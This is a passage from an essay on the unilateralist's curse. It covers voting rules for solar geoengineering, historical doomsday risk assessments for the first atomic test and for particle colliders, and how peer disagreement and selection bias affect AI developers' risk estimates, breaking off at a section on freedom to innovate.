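The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how bad too much cooling is compared with too little. If λ is 3/4, cooling too much is three times as bad as cooling too little by the same amount.

Now suppose the world considers slightly more cooling. Let F be the share of people who do not want any more. Each of them loses λ per unit of extra cooling, and each of the others gains 1 − λ. The extra cooling is worthwhile on balance if:

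(1 − λ)(1 − F) > λF

This simplifies to 1 − F > λ, which means cooling should increase only while the share of people who want more is greater than λ. A vote that requires a majority of λ for any increase will therefore stop at the best level. By the same reasoning, a minority of 1 − λ should be able to reduce cooling.

Weitzman suggested λ = 3/4, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. Countries might, for example, vote in a world assembly in proportion to their populations, with three quarters of the votes needed to increase the cooling and one quarter to reduce it. That threshold corresponds to too much cooling being three times as bad as too little. If it were only twice as bad, the required majority would be two thirds, and if it were four times as bad, four fifths.

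In an invented example, five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. The table adds up the losses of one person from each country, with λ = 3/4.

| Rule | Cooling chosen | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 0 | 0.800 |
| Three-quarters majority needed | 0.2° | 0.750 |
| Simple majority needed | 0.5° | 0.975 |
| Any country may act alone | 1.5° | 3.225 |

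The free driver causes by far the largest loss. The three-quarters rule gives the best result, though in this example it is only slightly better than a complete ban.

Weitzman acknowledged that the result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must have the same λ, and losses must grow in proportion to the distance from each person's preferred level. If one country faces famine and another mild discomfort, people in both still get one vote each. He also admitted that binding international votes have very few precedents and called his proposal naive.

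The particles used in geoengineering fall out of the stratosphere and need constant replacement. If a large programme suddenly stopped, the warming it had hidden would return within a few years, as the physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert warned in La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*. Under Weitzman's rule, a quarter of the votes would be enough to force such a stop, even when stopping could be more dangerous than continuing. Any real version of the rule would need to limit how quickly the programme could be reduced.

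Weitzman also assumed that other countries could not easily cancel the cooling. But Lockley (2019), in *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, raised the possibility that one country's unilateral cooling would provoke others into deliberate warming. The free driver would then no longer be sure of getting its way, and a dangerous contest could follow.

### How many countries could act

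Bostrom and colleagues imagined twenty countries able to cool the planet, and Armstrong thought that most cities could afford it. More recent research suggests that far fewer actors could do it. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century and need at least a hundred specialised aircraft. They concluded that only ten states could manage this technically, and that only the United States and China could do it alone against strong opposition.

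In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that somebody goes ahead rises steeply with the number of independent actors. For a step with V = −1, it is 29% with two actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

The work would also be slow. Smith (2024) estimated that reaching the target would take roughly two decades from a funded decision, because no suitable aircraft exist. Other countries would have years to object, offer help with the underlying problem or threaten sanctions. SRM360's guide *Unilateral Deployment* likewise concludes that constraints would make acting alone less attractive to powerful countries. A free driver in geoengineering is therefore far less able to act alone than the low cost suggests.

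Smaller actors could still cause trouble. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner explored whether private groups could do solar geoengineering with many small high-altitude balloons. According to The Wire China (2022), American intelligence agencies warned in 2021 of an "increasing chance" that countries would test and deploy geoengineering unilaterally.

### What firms and governments have done

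An American start-up, Make Sunsets, already sends up weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits", as Green Prophet described in *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its launches are far too small to change the climate, but they show that a company can start geoengineering without the agreement of the people living below.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, had raised $75 million by September 2026 and hopes to sell its sunlight-reflecting technology to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The company says that about a million tonnes of its particles a year, at a cost of $10 billion, could cool the planet by about half a degree (Último Segundo 2026, *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo*). So far it has carried out only laboratory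 tests.

Stardust claims that its particles are safer than sulphur. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago and one of the researchers who counted the ten capable states, said that the company was greatly exaggerating its confidence in that claim, and that secret technology and the pursuit of profit conflict with the openness such research needs. Stardust does not propose to cool the planet on its own initiative, but if it succeeds, governments that could never have developed the technology might be able to buy it, which would increase the number of possible free drivers.

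The scientific uncertainty is also large enough that honest governments could reach opposite conclusions. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, a 2026 interview with Dakota Gruener of the research organisation Reflective, Roberts mentioned a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Climate models consistently project that particles would cool the planet within months, but they differ on whether rainfall in some regions would increase or decrease, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026).

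Governments have done little together about solar geoengineering. Members of the UN Environment Assembly have considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither. According to Green, in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*, Switzerland campaigned unsuccessfully for the UN to regulate it, and no national government body has taken up its cause.

After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025. A local ban keeps launches out of one territory, but particles released elsewhere still spread around the world, so the most permissive country with the means to act still decides. Hundreds of academics have therefore supported a campaign, begun in 2022, for an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would refuse to deploy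 the technology, fund its development or allow outdoor experiments. If Horton and colleagues are right, the agreement would depend mainly on whether the United States and China took part.

Messages to extraterrestrials are even less regulated. Anyone with access to a powerful radio transmitter can send one, and nobody can recall it. Astronomers sent a message from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974, and another group sent one from Norway to a nearby star in 2017. The International Academy of Astronautics has called for international consultation before anyone replies to a signal from space, but its declaration is not binding. People disagree about whether such messages are dangerous or merely useless. They are unlikely to find out soon, since a reply would take years even from a nearby star and could take centuries from a distant one.

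### Galileo and other dissenters

An obvious drawback of the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. They called this embarrassing for their argument. In the version published in 2016, their discussion does not mention Galileo, but they still concede that universal conformity might have made history worse.

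They replied that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, the curse may still be real, because another rule might have done better. In the table of voting rules, for example, the average proposal is worth +0.21 when anyone can act, which is much better than the zero that comes from never acting, but less than half of what a majority vote achieves.

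The working paper also raises the possibility that earlier societies were too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. In that case, removing it could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think science may have changed since Galileo's time, because scientists now win prizes for originality and face less pressure to conform.

They also considered that humanity may simply have been lucky. Repeated success would normally be good evidence against luck, but the many bets on science and innovation may in effect have been one large bet that happened to pay off. If so, past good results give little reassurance about the next, more powerful technology.

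David Hornbein rejected most of this reasoning in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020). He argued that people already face many pressures to conform, including loyalty to friends, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. His examples of beneficial lone actors include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

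Not all of these examples count against the principle. It covers people who share an aim but disagree about the means, and Tubman's opponents did not share her aim. Hospitals could have tried handwashing and stopped if it failed. Hornbein accepted that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thought that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals play only a minor part. *The Progressive* published the hydrogen bomb's mechanism for what its staff saw as good reasons, which is evidence against this.

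He was more convincing when he asked opponents of a step to argue about its specific harms. An appeal to the curse does not show whether a particular step is good, and people can misuse it to silence a critic. One commenter on the essay added that a majority may be weak evidence, because if 90% of a population take their opinion from the same guru, they have in effect cast one vote. The commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which preserves independent opinions and closely resembles the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues.

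Armstrong took a middle position. He accepted the mathematics but argued that societies often benefit from individual errors. Most entrepreneurs, for example, overestimate their ideas and fail, but the economy benefits because so many try. Outside the three areas of concern he identified, described earlier, he expected existing institutions to limit the curse.

Geoengineering partly supports his view. No country has tried to cool the planet over the objections of the rest, and practical obstacles make a surprise attempt unlikely. But negotiations have produced no binding rule, while private companies have gone ahead with balloons and proprietary particles. Armstrong added that a large technology company should be more cautious than a small one, because governments find it hard to withdraw a product once it is popular. He had consumer technology in mind, but the point applies at least as strongly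 to a frontier developer.

### Who should have a vote

Conformity can also strengthen people who already have too much power. The working paper gives the example of mafia bosses in a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. If each defers to the others, the cartel survives, and society would be better off if they found cooperation harder. Companies that agree to delay a dangerous product face a milder version of this problem. The meetings and trust that let them restrain themselves could also help them fix prices or exclude competitors. Such an agreement is easier to defend if outsiders can see what the companies discuss.

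The case of Daniel Ellsberg raises the question of who belongs to the group. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials with access to them presumably opposed publication. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he could have imagined a vote that included the American public, who might well have wanted to know.

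Ellsberg could not have held that vote without revealing the documents, and any would-be leaker can imagine a public that agrees with them. A hypothetical vote therefore restrains people only if they predict its result honestly. It is more reliable when people have independent evidence of what outsiders want, such as an election or a survey on the same issue.

The simplest electorate is everyone able to take the step. These people are usually easy to identify and often know the most. But their vote can be badly skewed, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. Suppose twenty countries consider a form of geoengineering with V = −1. On average, about three will judge it beneficial and build the aircraft. If only those three vote and none has changed its mind, they will approve it unanimously. If all twenty vote, the chance that a majority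 approves it is less than 1 in 10,000.

The same concern applies to a vote among frontier AI developers. They are not all optimists, since some of their founders fear the technology, but many people who thought it too dangerous to build will have chosen other work.

A wider electorate could include everyone competent to judge the step, which corrects the skew without losing much expertise, but somebody would have to decide who counts as competent. It could also include everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three actors able to take a step think it is good, while almost all the millions it would affect think it is bad. Outsiders may lack crucial information, but that depends partly on how much the insiders are willing to tell them. Whether the millions have a right to vote is a separate question.

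A different problem arises when an actor wants to vote but will not accept defeat. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could all carry out the same geoengineering project. Four promise to obey the majority, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth from the vote, since it would influence their decisions without limiting its own. Excluding it could also give other nations a reason to make the promise.

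But excluding the fifth nation does not stop it from acting. If the four need three votes to proceed and the fifth follows its own estimate, a project with V = −1 goes ahead about 17% of the time. That is much less than the 57.8% when all five act alone, but more than five times the 3.1% when all five accept a majority vote.

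## Whose estimate of the risk counts: the first atomic test, particle colliders and AI

A majority vote does better than letting anyone act alone because it combines several estimates of the risk. It does not help if everyone making the estimates has the same interest in the answer, or if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Physicists have twice had to judge whether their own work might destroy the Earth, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. Both times they could at least calculate the risk, and the disputes over those calculations are useful background for the much vaguer estimates that people give for AI.

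### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley, California, to work on nuclear weapons. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller asked whether the heat from a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, could make light atoms fuse, and then whether it might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each burst of fusion heated the surrounding air enough to start another, the reaction could spread around the world.

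Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both are positively charged, could get close enough to react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

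In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest version of the argument in a secret report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the bomb project's main research site. The fire could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it, so they compared the gain with the loss. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their heat to electrons, and the hot electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes.

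Because they had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the assumed temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The burning region would have needed a radius of about 57 metres to retain its energy. By the report's figures, heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the bomb tested in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A much larger fireball would also lose energy as electrons passed it to the escaping light. The report's summary describes this as an additional safety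 factor, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Konopinski and his co-authors still ended by mentioning a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable". Two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did that work in 1979 and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

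Konopinski and his co-authors were therefore right, but in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, supplied much of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) takes this as a reason to doubt that the wartime scientists had really managed the risk, since they had spent less time on the earlier problem and knew less about fusion. An error of that size would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6, though that factor applied only at temperatures far higher than any bomb of 1945 could reach.

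### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Neither number could have come from the 1946 report. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Bethe objected in print that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". The article also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

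In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) was less willing to dismiss the story. Compton never corrected it, although it suggested that he had gambled with the future of humanity. Kent asked Bethe about it through a colleague in 2000, and Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". If Compton did say it, the figure is some evidence of how much danger he would have accepted, but not of how much danger there was. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths.

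Compton, the senior official to whom Oppenheimer had taken the problem, also seems to have remained uneasy for years. Bethe said that Compton "didn't see my calculations", or Konopinski's better ones, so he never read the argument that solved the problem.

The two of them had decided to press ahead while the physicists quantified the risk, partly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The 1946 report remained secret until 1973. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than these calculations did, and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb for their country, which could have biased them. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis while a "red team" looked for the strongest case against the test. He also thinks that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for everyone else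 that the checking was thorough enough. Daniel Ellsberg complained to The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth.

Telling a political leader would not have been enough to ensure a good decision. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit. Speer got no definite answer and passed the worry on to Hitler, who disliked the idea and later joked about it. Neither Speer nor Hitler could assess the physics. According to Nautilus, Germany held back because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time, not because of this risk.

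American scientists discussed the question openly after the war. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" before explaining why the air would not burn. That same month, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned him about plans to explode a bomb under water. Bridgman mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had taken even a slight risk of this kind on flimsy evidence.

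### Strange matter, black holes and the Moon

The next scare came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek called a disaster at the collider "not plausible", but his remarks set off a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

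The main fear was of *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks, which are absent from ordinary atoms. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, and the collider made a negatively charged strangelet that survived long enough to slow down, the strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei. Physicists also considered whether a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

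Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Busza, Jaffe and Sandweiss, to review these possibilities. They concluded that theory alone "firmly excluded" a strangelet catastrophe. They also relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly strike bodies in space. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years.

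Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for a collider. Whatever they create flies on at great speed and may pass through without reacting, while two beams meeting head on can leave debris that barely moves. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, working at the European laboratory CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would eventually blow up, so the observed number of stellar explosions limits how often such collisions can produce dangerous strangelets.

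These arguments gave upper bounds on the risk, not estimates. The table shows the bounds for ten years of operation. Its last column shows the expected deaths in a population of six billion if the true risk equaled the bound.

| Reviewers and assumptions | Chance of catastrophe is below | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
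| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, less favourable | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, least favourable | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent mainly objected to how people used these figures. Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, which is the expected number of deaths from a 2 in 100 million risk of killing everyone. He argued that the risk is at least as bad as those certain deaths, since most of us would accept a moderate loss to avoid a small chance of an enormous one with the same expected size. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but leaving the population out would treat the death of everyone on Earth like the death of one person.

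Kent also found an elementary mistake in the first version of the Brookhaven review, which described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". He later guessed at the source of the mistake. If a catastrophe at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them would be about e^−10,000, effectively zero. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one such strangelet there on average, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^−1, about 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance.

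Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wrote that in their revised paper Busza and colleagues no longer claimed to know what risk was acceptable, and conceded that some hypothetical strangelets would invalidate all the observational bounds. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

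He acknowledged that the true risk may well be zero and that he had not examined whether the theoretical arguments were convincing enough by themselves. He also acknowledged leaving out the benefits of the research, though he thought that a project's benefits could justify a risk without making it negligible.

Some officials and physicists compared the risk from the collider with the risk from asteroids, which might cause human extinction with a probability of roughly one in a billion per year. They argued that a much smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent answered that natural deaths do not justify building a factory that kills people. He preferred to extend existing safety policy. Britain's radiation authority wanted the risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the whole of humanity,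 that standard requires a risk far below 1 in 10^15 per year. Counting future generations would make it stricter.

Kent's more modest practical proposal was that scientists and the public should settle what risk is acceptable before anyone plans the experiment, and that people with no stake in it should take part in the assessment.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which collides protons at much higher energies, raised a different worry because some theories allowed it to create tiny black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed that process. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three layers of argument that the black holes would be harmless. First, they should evaporate under several different theories. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped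 similar ones produced by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Opponents sued to stop both colliders and failed. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit over American participation in the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the collider was safe.

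### The chance that the argument is wrong

A judge who did reach that question would have to consider the chance that the reasoning behind a tiny risk estimate is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in spoken remarks at Oxford. The chance of an error in any scientist's reasoning is far higher than that.

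Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs P(X), the chance all things considered:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so we allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, we put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The table varies these assumptions.

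| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10.04% |

Lowering the reported risk from one in a billion to Mangano's 10^−40 makes almost no difference. Finding and removing flaws in the argument matters much more. Correcting for possible flaws also becomes unimportant when the reported risk is already high.

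The chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the best journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Dar and colleagues derived their strangelet bound in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

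The Brookhaven argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. People can exist only on planets that have survived, so observers would find their own planet intact even in a dangerous universe. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the time at which planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is even more reassuring than the original estimate. The episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in a safety argument for years, although most such flaws do not mean disaster.

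The weakest part of the method is the risk if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. Ord and colleagues admit this, and ask how low that risk would have to be. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume it was that low without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that a mistake in a calculation doesn't make black holes more dangerous, and that every known theory would have to fail in one particular direction for a disaster to happen.

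Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They replied that without a plausible mechanism for harm, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. For real risks, they recommended independent replication and several separate arguments, and they praised the LHC's safety case for using several layers of argument. Those layers help only to the extent that they can fail separately, and Kent pointed out that the observational bounds for strangelets rest partly on the same theory as the other arguments.

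### Estimates for AI

Nobody has a calculation like Bethe's for AI. He knew the forces between nuclei and could compute how nuclei would behave at temperatures no one had produced. No comparable theory predicts what a system more capable than its makers will do, and AI has no natural equivalent of the cosmic-ray collisions that provide evidence about the safety of colliders.

People who want a number must therefore rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to cite, and the shuttle broke apart after lift-off. Imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in managing risk, and a decision to go ahead relies on some estimate, even if nobody states it.

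Leading people in AI have given estimates that are very high by the standards of the earlier cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance that it wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. Hubinger, at Anthropic, gave a similar estimate of above 10% within ten years. Amodei's estimate of 1 in 4 is higher but may include outcomes that people survive. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction implies 800 million expected deaths. A 10% risk is also more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

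Other leaders give warnings without numbers. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid this. Some scientists disagree. In the same Common Dreams report, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

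These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods, and the people giving them seldom say what course of action they assume. A 10% estimate that assumes today's safety methods is compatible with a 1% estimate that assumes better ones. Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone answered the same question. The rest comes from different expectations about how capable AI will become and how well people will control it.

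The formula of Ord and colleagues is most useful here for testing claims that a risk is very small. A developer might argue that its next model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred times the developer's figure. The same adjustment barely changes an estimate of 20%, and could as easily lower it as raise it.

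### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose two researchers have read the same evidence, are equally capable, and have discussed the question thoroughly. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%. Each has reason to doubt their own estimate, because someone just as likely to be right reached a very different one.

Philosophers disagree about how much doubt is appropriate. On the *equal-weight view*, each researcher should give the other's estimate as much weight as their own. A simple average of the two estimates is about 10%. Averaging the odds on a multiplicative scale, where moving from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 10%, gives about 1.6%. Both figures are above the break-even risk of about 1 in 800, or 0.125%, in the earlier example of a technology that would save 10 million lives but might kill everyone. The optimistic researcher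 would go ahead based on their own estimate alone, but not after combining it with the other's by either method.

Others hold that people may keep a conclusion they have good reasons for, since disagreement does not make a sound argument worse. This view is persuasive when one side has found the other's mistake. Bethe had no reason to move halfway towards Compton's estimate of three in a million, because he had done the calculation and Compton had not seen it. There is no such calculation for AI, so confidence that the other person has simply made an error is much harder to justify.

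If a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% allows a 10% chance that a peer's estimate of 20% is right, their own estimate rises to about 2.1%, twenty-one times higher. If the peer makes the same concession, their estimate falls only to 18%. Disagreement among peers therefore gives people with very low estimates the strongest reason to reconsider.

There has to be some limit to this, or anyone could push up everybody's estimates by announcing a frightening number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* addresses this worry by considering how reliable the people raising the concern are. It adds that the worry applies to tiny probabilities, and that those claimed for AI are far from tiny. Ten researchers who only repeat Hinton's estimate also add little to it.

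### Who chooses to build

People who think a technology is too dangerous mostly choose other work, so the average opinion of those who build it can be too favourable even if everyone is honest. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 equally informed people are divided evenly among five estimates of the risk from AI, and the more dangerous they think it is, the less likely they are to join an AI developer.

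| Estimated chance of catastrophe | People with this estimate | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 5% | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 40% | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The whole group's average estimate is 15.2%, but the average among the 250 who join is 6.8%. A survey of the developers' staff would therefore give less than half the full group's figure. The gap can widen if employees who become more worried leave, as Coxon did.

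Selection is more complicated in practice, because people weigh everything they expect from AI, not only the risk. Amodei accepts a high risk and builds anyway. Someone like him may expect enormous benefits, or may believe that others would build it less safely, an argument that the next section examines. Some researchers join a company because they are worried and want to make its models safer. Critics are a selected group too, since people who expect AI to be harmless are unlikely to campaign against it. Ord and colleagues warned that a protester's wish to find danger can distort a risk assessment as much as an advocate's wish to find safety.

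Financial interest adds a bias that selection alone would not produce. Developers' leaders and many of their employees own shares whose value depends on continuing. This can bias even honest estimates, since people tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. High estimates from these people are striking because their interests would normally push the numbers down. They are not conclusive, though, because a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how capable it is, and the speaker may give up little by making it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang's essay never said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene.

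AI developers also assess their own work, as the designers of the atomic bomb did. Kent's remedy can be applied even without a calculation. Before knowing the estimate, a developer could state what level of risk would make it stop, and it could leave the estimate to people who gain nothing from going ahead. Ord and colleagues suggested dividing the assessors into two teams, one to estimate the risk objectively and the other to try to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other in turn. Either arrangement would be harder for AI than for colliders. The physics of strangelets was public, so Kent could find the mistakes from Cambridge, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them.

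## The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers may misjudge the risk of their own work, but others might judge it worse. People who would leave the decision to developers argue that outsiders know too little and act too slowly, that having to ask permission stifles useful inventions, and that governments could abuse control over AI. Their most influential argument is that a careful developer who stops only makes way for a careless one. Hardly anyone uses these arguments to oppose all rules. Amodei has stated several of them well, yet he now wants binding legislation, and some of the best replies to them are in his own essays.

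### Knowledge and speed

Only the companies that train frontier models see how those models behave during development, so a regulator starts out knowing much less. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei connects this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs, so their rules tend to be both burdensome and ineffective.

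His evidence comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models is very likely to go wrong, and that the company has seen this happen several times. Requirements that turn out to matter little take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can amend a law. If even developers struggle to write good rules in advance, outsiders will probably do worse.

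Developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them in writing the rules but a weaker reason to let them make the decision, because knowing how a model works is not enough to judge how much risk eight billion people should accept. Outsiders can also learn much of what developers know if companies have to share it. Amodei proposes compulsory tests by qualified third parties, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft, and a government power to block models that fail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", partly because they know best how to use their models.

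One argument for leaving the decision to developers is that AI changes faster than the law can. Congress can take several years to act, while a developer can change its own rules in days. Amodei writes that in those years AI could go from an "amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

But a legislature can set up an agency to write and revise the technical rules, as legislatures have done for aviation. Several legislatures can also try different approaches at once. Opponents of a national law that would override American states' AI laws argue that rapid change makes such experiments more valuable, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If the law still cannot keep up, AI development can slow down, which Amodei himself has recommended since September 2026.

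### Freedom to innovate

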